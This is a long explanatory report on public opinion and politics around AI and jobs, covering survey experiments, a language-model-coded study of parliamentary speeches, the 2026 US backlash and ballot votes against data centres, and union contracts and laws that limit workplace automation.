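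In November 2023, the political scientist Beatrice Magistro and her co-authors asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge particular policies, according to Northeastern University. Each participant read four scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25 per cent. Participants then rated five possible policy responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support).

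The results appeared in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Coming AI Backlash*, which Eric Vandenbroeck's website reproduces. Retraining had the highest average, at about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Neither would stop an employer from using AI, and both could encourage it by making labour and imported materials more expensive.

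Magistro and her co-authors write that supporters of every party preferred retraining, but in their own figures Republicans rated immigration limits highest, at an average of 4.0, compared with about 3.5 for retraining. Many voters who misdirected their anger about robots would apparently do the same with AI. Participants could also support all five policies without having to pay for any of them.

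People weigh the benefits of AI as well as the threat to jobs. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a study of 6,000 people in the same two countries, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found that respondents cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment. Respondents, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring. Lower prices could therefore build support for AI among people who fear it at work, much as cheap bread did for free trade in Britain.

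Support for restricting AI is strongest among people who expect it to harm consumers and replace workers. Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI and grouped them by their answers. Those who expected these harms preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the delaying policies could include heavy regulation or bans on certain systems, and that optimists preferred education and retraining. Respondents' beliefs about AI already followed party lines.

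An experiment by Battiston and colleagues narrowed the divide between people who liked the technology and people who disliked it. Pessimistic messages had more effect on those who already liked it, and optimistic messages had more effect on those who disliked it. But the researchers decided which message each person read. In an election, voters hear mostly from politicians they already support, so the same messages could push them further apart.

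### Fear for one's own job and fear for society

Workers' own risk of losing their jobs only weakly predicts what they want done. *Unpacking Technological Risks*, a study in Spain by Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, distinguishes between fear of being replaced by a machine, general worry about technology at work, and "technostress", the strain of coping with new tools. Fear of replacement correlated only modestly with support for some kinds of redistribution. General worry and technostress were both associated with support for slowing or preventing technological change, but not with support for redistribution.

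The earlier paper *Workers support for policies to address digitalization-related risks* (Bicchi, Gallego and Kuo, 2023) found little link between any of these concerns and support for compensation or retraining. The link with support for restriction is therefore more reliable, and it matches the earlier Spanish survey in which worried workers wanted change to slow down. But these are correlations, and people who distrust change in general may dislike both new software and the firms that introduce it.

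In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested how using AI affects people's views of it. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group became no more afraid of losing their jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to consider AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

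Yet the ChatGPT group was more likely to think that the government should provide training. It was also slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, though this could be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues infer that people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others. This is plausible, but they did not measure that worry directly, and the increase in support for training came entirely from men. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account. The 2023 chatbot also needed constant direction, and using a system that can do a day's work alone might leave people less optimistic.

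In a 2025 experiment, Massimo Anelli and co-authors showed workers a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the video changed support for measures such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These workers watched AI do the task without them, whereas the British participants had its help with a task. Personal experience of AI may therefore lead people to demand restrictions only when the AI appears to replace them.

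Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. On average, the news had only a modest effect on support for regulation, but the effect was strong among people who knew more about technology. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24 per cent knew that language models work by prediction. Opinion could harden as more people learn what AI can do, although people who already know a lot about technology may differ from the rest in other ways.

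### What politicians say in 33 parliaments

Voters support restricting AI far more than most politicians do. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches in each language found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work, either directly or through subjects such as productivity.

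For each speech, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and up to two policy responses. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model's labels for policy responses scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, and 0.83 on a second set that included many speeches chosen for their difficulty. Errors of this size could not reverse the main result, because enablement was more than twice as common as any other response.

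| Response | Share of all responses | Main subjects, with their share of that response |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%), adoption and public-sector capacity (31.3%) |
| Restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%), safeguards against displacement (27.2%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%), research and AI talent (28.9%) |
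| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%), shorter working hours (36.0%) |

Even the figure for restriction overstates how many politicians wanted to limit the replacement of workers. Safeguards against displacement make up only about 6 per cent of all responses. Almost a quarter of the restriction category consists of rules meant to be compatible with innovation, which may restrict very little. Copyright can protect people's livelihoods, but its supporters often want AI companies to pay for creative work rather than stop using it, just as the musicians' union wanted record companies to pay.

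Compensation was rare on any definition. Chueri and Törnberg found 125 mentions of it, including mentions of shorter working hours, which the Factory Acts and the thirty-hour bill used as a restriction. Without the mentions of shorter hours, the share falls to about 1.5 per cent. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a group that demands compensation.

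Parties differed more over what AI would do than over how often they discussed it. Among radical-left speeches that took a view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to work, and restriction was the most common response. Greens leaned towards seeing AI as a threat but were evenly split between restricting and enabling it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but favoured enabling AI overall. This is striking given their historic ties to trade unions, though many of their voters now have secure, well-paid jobs that AI might improve.

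Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties all described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches. The radical right did not campaign against AI at work, even though voters exposed to robots have tended to support radical-right parties. Around a third of its speeches mentioned a threat, but the study's definition of threats includes falling behind in the AI economy, which is usually an argument for faster adoption.

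Chueri and Törnberg explain the radical right's position by the way it usually argues. A party that talks about national strength can easily present AI as a race against other countries, while workplace regulation fits its programme less well. Immigration may be another reason, since Magistro and her co-authors point out that some governments and parties hostile to immigration, including Japan's government, promote AI as a substitute for foreign workers. Some on the radical right may still disagree with its average position, and American right-wing populists have sometimes sided with the left against AI companies.

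Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6 per cent in early 2026. Taiwan and Singapore discussed the subject most, but leaving them out does not change the pattern. American, Canadian and German politicians mostly stressed opportunities, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were more likely to warn of threats.

### From speeches to policy

Speeches show what politicians want to be heard saying, which can be a poor guide to what they enact. The thirty-hour week had loud support in 1933 but never became law. In 1897, Britain made employers in certain industries pay compensation for accidents at work, whoever was at fault, even though opinion had hardly changed. Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that coalition bargaining, courts, officials, unions and employers all influence the final policy.

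Parties in government were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour enabling it, while opposition parties tended to describe it as a threat and favour restricting it. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. So some of the demand for restriction came from parties that could not pass laws at the time. They might restrict AI after winning an election, or they might become more enthusiastic about it once they were responsible for economic growth.

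Existing programmes such as unemployment insurance will compensate many displaced workers even if politicians never discuss AI, much as existing benefits did after the China shock. The small share for compensation shows only that few politicians were proposing anything more.

The speeches also come only from national parliaments, usually from the lower house. They don't cover union contracts, court rulings or state and town laws, any of which could restrict AI before national parliaments do. They end in April 2026. Garekar reports that by June, Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies to create a public wealth fund. Chueri and Törnberg had found almost no talk in the speeches of sharing the gains from AI in this way.

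Chueri and Törnberg are right to be cautious about concluding from the speeches and polls that politicians are ignoring voters, because the surveys covered different countries and years, and the questions differ too. A voter who supports a robot tax in a survey may care much more about rent or immigration, and a politician who knows this has little reason to spend time on the tax.

But politicians who wait for mass layoffs may find it harder to help. Magistro and her co-authors argue that people who expect to gain from a technology have the most reason to promise compensation before it spreads, while they still need others' consent. Once the technology is in place, reversing it costs too much and the winners no longer need to keep their promise. The West Coast dockworkers secured their payments while employers still needed their agreement to bring in the machines.

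## Opposition to data centres and the 2026 US elections

Opposition to AI in the United States has had its clearest effect on data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings that hold the computers AI runs on. Residents first fought individual projects over water, noise and farmland. By the summer of 2026 both parties were running advertisements against data centres, and on 3 November voters in ten states voted against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents have stopped projects worth many billions of dollars, but the industry has so far kept building at a record pace.

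Data centres are easier to obstruct than most machines because they need permission. A farmer in 1820 could buy a threshing machine without asking anyone, but a data centre developer may need a council to rezone the land, a utility to connect the power and a state agency to approve the wells. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centres are also easier to obstruct than AI itself, since residents can hardly stop a company from releasing it.

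### From zoning disputes to a national issue

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI firm 10a Labs, was among the first to count disputes over data centres. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years to early 2025. It found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, and listed 142 activist groups in 24 states. The groups complained about utility bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space. Early in 2026, officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, rejected a $12 billion campus, one of the largest refusals up to then, according to the investment firm GQG.

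The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reported. It then barely grew, reaching 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, according to a survey cited by Davis and Olson (2026) in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*.

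Voters had their first direct say in April, when 66 per cent in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a rule requiring public approval for large tax-funded development districts, which cities also use to attract data centres (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). In June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, decided on California's first permanent data centre ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026)).

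Public opinion also shifted quickly. In September 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found that 44 per cent of Americans favoured data centres and 42 per cent opposed them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Opposition grew, but the size of the change is uncertain because the two polls asked different questions of different people.

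Candidates then took up the issue. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, counts more than $45 million of spending on campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres between January and August. About $22 million of this supported Republicans and $21 million supported Democrats, and both sides mostly complained about tax breaks and electricity bills. The race for governor of Georgia accounted for $12.8 million. Six of the nine advertisements there used data centres to suggest that one Republican, Burt Jones, was corrupt, so some of the money paid for an argument about corruption rather than about data centres themselves.

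Politicians who had courted the industry changed their position. Governor Greg Abbott had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", but by August, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, he wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas and end their tax breaks.

### What the ballot measures did

Bonatesta (2026) sorts the 41 measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The table groups these 40 results by their effect.

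| Result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, such as on large facilities only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Refusal to open particular land to data centres | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote required for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Rejection of terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
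| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Advisory vote with no legal force | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

About three-quarters of the results were therefore binding, but only 20 were bans or moratoriums. Some results had little immediate effect. Alhambra, California, voted to lock in its existing ban. All four refusals of land in Ohio were in Wilmington, where the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

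Other measures could matter more. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The limit allows a small server building but not an AI campus. Meta's planned campus in Piqua, Ohio, could use up to 1,400 megawatts. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

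Lundry, who built a website to track the votes, counts 47 measures instead of 41, probably in large part because he includes seven moratoriums in Maine and Bonatesta includes three. In his count, opponents won 46 measures and 73 per cent of roughly 260,000 votes. Many measures reached the ballot only because residents had petitioned for them, so these voters were not a representative sample of the country.

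The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 per cent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot text did not mention data centres. Opponents of data centres averaged 76 per cent of the vote where the text mentioned them and 64 per cent in the nine measures where it did not. The measures also differed in other ways, but naming data centres seems to increase the vote against them.

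### Did data centres decide the elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in states including Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Several winners had campaigned against data centres. Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott in Texas after promising a moratorium, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio from Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026), an article in The Conversation, attributes the party's wins partly to this opposition.

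The main evidence that data centres influenced the elections is the NBC exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also relies on exit polling. But a voter can call many issues major, and the NBC question combined data centres with AI. The poll also can't show which party gained, because candidates from both parties were attacking data centres.

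Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists many other reasons for the result, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Two races also suggest that data centres did not decide the result. In Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley", and in Pennsylvania the Republican accused Governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Democrats won the governorship and the whole legislature in both states, according to Garofalo. Crowley's supporters had promised to keep data centres from raising bills, and Shapiro had imposed new rules, so neither race clearly tested whether support for data centres loses votes. Still, the attacks evidently did not outweigh the swing to the Democrats.

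An analysis by the organisation Humans First found that Republican counties with data centre projects swung away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Democrats gained in most of the country that year, so this correlation is little evidence that the projects caused the swing unless similar counties without them swung less. The Daily Yonder, a rural news outlet, found that local data centres had a mixed effect on rural counties.

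The evidence that data centres influenced elections is stronger for smaller offices. Piqua's voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's data centre. In Georgia, Democrats won two of the five seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies in 2025, after a campaign about data centres and utility bills. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won a third seat in 2026 and gained control for the first time since 1996. Voters in these contests were judging officials with direct power over data centres or electricity prices. There is no comparable evidence that the issue decided a race for governor or the Senate.

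### An unusual coalition

Data centres need large plots, so developers have moved further into the countryside. This has brought conservative ranchers and farmers together with left-leaning environmental groups (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. A water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, running for the county commission as a Republican, said farmers and ranchers there feared for their water rights.

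Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres over pollution and utility costs for years before the election. In Texas, an organiser told Ruddock that rural residents resented hearing there was no money for their schools while data centres received billions.

National politicians on the left and right joined the opposition. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, both attack the AI companies as a threat to workers. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican primary for the House after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren object to the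 political power of large technology firms. It also describes the Guardrails Alliance, a group of AI company employees who collect small donations to campaign for stronger oversight of AI. They share an opponent with the ranchers but want rules for the technology, which a zoning board can't set.

A moratorium suits such a coalition because its members can agree that construction should stop without agreeing on the conditions for resuming it. A farmer might accept a data centre that used little water, and an environmental group might accept one that ran on clean power, but neither condition would satisfy someone who fears losing a job to AI. The coalition could therefore split once a government offers to allow construction under certain conditions instead of halting it.

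### Who wants data centres built

Building trades unions are data centres' most important supporters outside the industry. Their members work on many of the largest projects, and national union leaders told Levy that membership was growing faster than ever. Union members often answer residents' complaints at council meetings, which executives rarely do. Labour is divided because construction workers earn wages from building data centres whether or not AI later displaces office workers.

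Many local governments want the tax revenue from data centres, and some have approved projects that their voters then rejected, as in Wilmington. The revenue can be hard for residents to see. States have offered data centres large sales tax exemptions, worth more than $1 billion a year in Texas, and much of the tax the companies do pay is property tax that goes to local governments.

President Trump has consistently supported data centres, saying they bring "enormous" jobs and taxes and help America compete with China. He also said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). But his administration tried to address the main complaint. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed its pledge to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need.

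The industry also had far more campaign money than its critics. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI, started with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The $140 million was about three times the total spending through August on advertisements mentioning data centres, although the fund's interests extended beyond data centres. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the opponents, says the industry's groups achieved little with their spending.

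### Electricity bills or fear of AI?

Many commentators think data centres stand in for AI. The Brookings commentaries call them a "proxy" for worries about jobs and about who controls the technology. Lundry disagrees, concluding from the ballot results, three voter surveys and 145 polls that the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the visible part of that issue.

A poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners seems to support the proxy explanation. Few opponents lived near a data centre, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), and a Fortune headline put the share at 8 per cent. The rest can't be objecting to noise from next door, but they may still worry about their bills, because a utility can spread the cost of new power lines and plants over all its customers. Milltown advises AI companies, which have an interest in showing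 that their opponents aren't neighbours.

Electricity is the best-documented worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise their electricity costs. The same people may also fear for their jobs, and the figure does not show which worry is greater. Even residents who are more bothered by AI have a reason to stress electricity and water, because a council can refuse a building that would strain the water supply but cannot stop the companies inside from automating office work elsewhere.

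Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, while 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear plant, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*. The gap is consistent with worry about electricity bills, since a data centre consumes electricity and a nuclear plant supplies it. Noise and land use can hardly explain the gap, because a nuclear plant is large and many people think it dangerous.

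Opposition kept growing after the companies signed the pledge to pay for power, which also suggests that electricity bills were not the whole problem. This evidence is limited, though, because many residents may not have heard of the pledge or may not have believed it.

Opposition to data centres is probably a proxy for opposition to AI in some of the national anger, but less so in the votes of particular towns. A fairer test would describe the same building to two groups, telling one that it will run AI and the other that it will store ordinary business data. Both groups would be guaranteed that nobody's bills will rise. Any difference in opposition between them would then be due to AI.

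### How much building has stopped

The published totals differ because they count different things. Data Center Watch counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and it put their combined value at $156 billion in 2025 (The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026)). Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion.

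Other counts cover only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that half of the $260 billion total fell between July and September. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the same three months, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for that period. Local governments formally rejected seven of them, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

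Heatmap also reports that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. The dollar figures exaggerate the industry's loss because a project's announced value covers several years of spending and developers often propose more sites than they expect to build. The $260 billion therefore isn't directly comparable to the $800 billion or more that Heatmap expected the largest technology companies to invest that year.

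Construction shows much less damage. The property firm CBRE reports that it was at a record in the first half of 2026 and that only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main markets was vacant (Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*). The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, with work on nearly half of it already well advanced. New York's statewide pause had delayed almost 1 gigawatt, about 2 per cent of that 50 gigawatts. These figures partly reflect permits that developers obtained before the backlash, so refusals in 2026 would reduce construction only later.

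Some projects move elsewhere, and investors told Axios, in *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026), that plenty of states would still have room. A project can also get around a refusal without moving. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, and its developer pursued the same site under county rules, with a design that did not need city water for cooling. In such cases, a local cancellation does not mean one fewer project nationally. Developers may have fewer places to go, though. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data centre construction in 2026, and Georgia then elected a governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants to pause it.

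### State pauses and the federal bill

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, a one-year pause on large new data centres. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. In September Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to halt permits. Hinojosa wants a moratorium to last until Texas has new rules covering property rights, air, electricity and water. Legislators could adopt these in a session that finishes around the middle of 2027. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45 per cent of planned data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. The restrictions may only be higher fees or stricter water rules, so much of that capacity could still be built.

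After the election, the J.P. Morgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga wrote that earlier efforts to slow data centre construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance", as Cameron reports. That describes the state and federal efforts fairly but the local ones less well, because a project rejected by a council may never return and Monterey Park's ban was meant to be permanent. Aliaga did expect longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. In another note, reported by the Chinese finance site 中金在线 (2026), J.P. Morgan predicted little change to spending plans at first and a real effect perhaps from 2028.

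Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have gone further with a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide until national safeguards exist. Congress has not passed it. In November some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor, also urged a national moratorium. Their party will control both houses from January 2027, but it would need two-thirds of the votes in each to override a Trump veto. Until then, opponents will have to rely mainly on states and towns, which already issue most of the permits.

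## Limits on AI in workplaces and services

Refusing a data centre doesn't stop a town's employers from using AI that runs elsewhere. People who want to limit how employers use AI have turned to union contracts, laws that require human involvement, dismissal rules and taxes. By December 2026, American unions had won enforceable terms in film and on the docks, while California's governor had vetoed the best-known bills requiring human involvement. Most limits in force let employers automate if they pay for it.

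### When a rule changes a firm's decision

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a firm employs ten clerks at $60,000 a year each. An AI system could do all their work. It would cost $1 million to install and $150,000 a year to run, and would last four years. Ignoring interest, the firm gains by adopting it if:

T × (S − R) > C

Here S is the yearly saving on labour, R is the yearly cost of running the system and complying with any rules, T is the number of years of use, and C is the one-off cost.

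| Rule | Calculation, in thousands of dollars | Gain over the system's life | Does the firm adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × (600 − 150) − 1,000 | +800 | Yes |
| A yearly audit costing $50,000 | 4 × (600 − 200) − 1,000 | +600 | Yes |
| A year's pay for each dismissed clerk | 4 × (600 − 150) − 1,600 | +200 | Yes |
| Four clerks must stay | 4 × (360 − 150) − 1,000 | −160 | No |
| Two-year delay, then four years of use | 4 × (600 − 150) − 1,000 | +800 | Yes, two years later |
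| Two-year delay, then only two years of use | 2 × (600 − 150) − 1,000 | −100 | No |

The staffing rule works because it reduces the saving every year. It has to be strict enough, since a firm that had to keep only three clerks would still gain $80,000 and adopt the system. A delay doesn't usually prevent adoption unless the system would soon be obsolete.

Falling prices can stop a staffing rule from deterring automation. If the cost of installation fell to $500,000 after two years, a firm that had to keep four clerks would gain $340,000 by adopting the system. The delay would still give the clerks two years to retrain or retire.

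A rule that makes workers more expensive encourages automation. Suppose an AI system costs $2 million to install and would save a firm $1.8 million over four years, after running costs. The firm keeps its clerks. If a new law adds 10 per cent to the cost of employing each clerk, the saving rises to $2.04 million and the firm automates. A higher minimum wage or payroll tax can therefore speed up the job losses that its supporters fear, although it also raises the pay or benefits of workers who keep their jobs.

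### Union contracts

Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the terms in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. If that material is a screenplay, the studio must pay the writer for a first draft instead of the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio may still generate screenplays, but this saves little if it then needs a writer.

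WGA members approved a new contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It runs to May 2030 and keeps the earlier AI terms. Studios must now also notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss payment, but the WGA's summary includes no right to refuse the licensing.

Another clause may protect more work, although it does not mention AI. From January 2027, it requires more streaming and pay-television series to employ two writers during production, in addition to the head writer. A studio covered by this clause has to pay these writers regardless of what its software can do, just as the firm in the example has to keep four clerks.

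Actors also went on strike in 2023, and their 2026 contract covers "synthetics", AI-generated performers that look human but do not depict any identifiable person, of which Tilly Norwood is the best known. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to ask producers who used a synthetic to pay an actor's usual wage into a fund. Studio sources said the studios found this "Tilly Tax" unacceptable because they had no established use of synthetics to regulate.

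Instead, producers agreed that they do not intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that it adds value even compared with a digital replica, which is an AI copy of a real actor who must consent and be paid. They must also notify the union and bargain with it. If they break these terms, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than an actor's pay.

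The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator could make the rule strict or nearly worthless. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. The delay may deter a producer who has already booked a studio and a crew, but one who plans ahead can build the month into the schedule.

The contract also protects the actors' ability to strike. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers cannot use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse the work. Cinema musicians lost their fight against soundtracks because cinemas could run without them, and this clause makes it harder for studios to work without striking actors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves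 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported that more than 90 per cent of voters approved the contract, though only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won a more explicit ban. They struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered a 62 per cent raise over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks. The resulting contract runs to September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). The stated purpose of the ban was to protect jobs.

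The same contract allows semi-automated cranes, which move part of the way without human input. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers must add one job for each of these cranes, including those already in use. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, employers can have one worker operate several cranes by video, and the added jobs will be in maintenance. Even with the extra worker, a semi-automated crane needs less labour than an ordinary one. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. Both sides could reasonably say they had won, since a source told Fortune (2025) that the deal gave ports more leeway to introduce new technology.

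The employers' group USMX (2024) argued during the talks that modern cranes create work. It said that one terminal had been limited to 775,000 containers, but nearly doubled its volume after installing the cranes, and that hours worked rose just as much. But USMX chose the example, and some of the extra containers may have come from other ports, where dockworkers would have lost hours.

West Coast dockworkers have a separate union and a very different contract, in a tradition that goes back to their 1960 agreement. The contract forbids the union to interfere with employers' right to use "labor-saving devices", according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers. A terminal at Long Beach already runs driverless trucks and cranes. Dockworkers on both coasts can shut down ports, so bargaining power alone cannot explain the difference between their contracts,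 which also depends on what union leaders choose to ask for.

Journalists have enforced such terms. Garekar reports that the NewsGuild won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had produced error-filled reports without an editor's review, so the dispute concerned quality as well as jobs. Few American workers can bring such a case, since only about 6 per cent of those in the private sector belong to a union.

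### Trucks and taxis

Legislators can also require that a human do a job, which protects workers who have no union. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a human safety driver in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years. The legislature passed it in 2023. Supporters cited both safety and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), while technology companies and business groups opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that existing regulation was sufficient.

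Newsom (2024) vetoed a nearly identical bill the following year. In his veto message, he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. He said the state could both protect workers and encourage technology, and that the bill's backers had rejected his amendments.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the prohibition on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must first test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Ten trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year could complete both stages in a year, so the requirement only delays a company that has a working system.

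The Teamsters sued in August. Teamsters (2026) argues that the DMV ignored safety risks and avoided a required economic study by using a procedure for minor rules, which have less than $50 million in first-year costs or benefits. At $80,000 each, 625 drivers earn $50 million a year. The union says the DMV claimed that no jobs would disappear. In its complaint, quoted by the Missoula Current, the union says driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs.

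These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Few drivers will lose their jobs while companies are still testing, but the union's figure covers the state's employed drivers of heavy trucks and isn't tied to a date. A study of the first year alone would miss most of the effect. If the union wins, the court could repeal the rules, but the DMV could issue them again after doing the study. A new governor could also reverse the policy, as Xavier Becerra promised while campaigning for the office.

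Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that other states are writing their own rules for driverless trucks because there are no federal ones. The industry says the trucks can save lives and ease a driver shortage. Both sides therefore appeal to safety, which sounds less self-interested than wages or profits. The safety argument is risky for the union because good crash data would answer it but would not answer an objection based on jobs.

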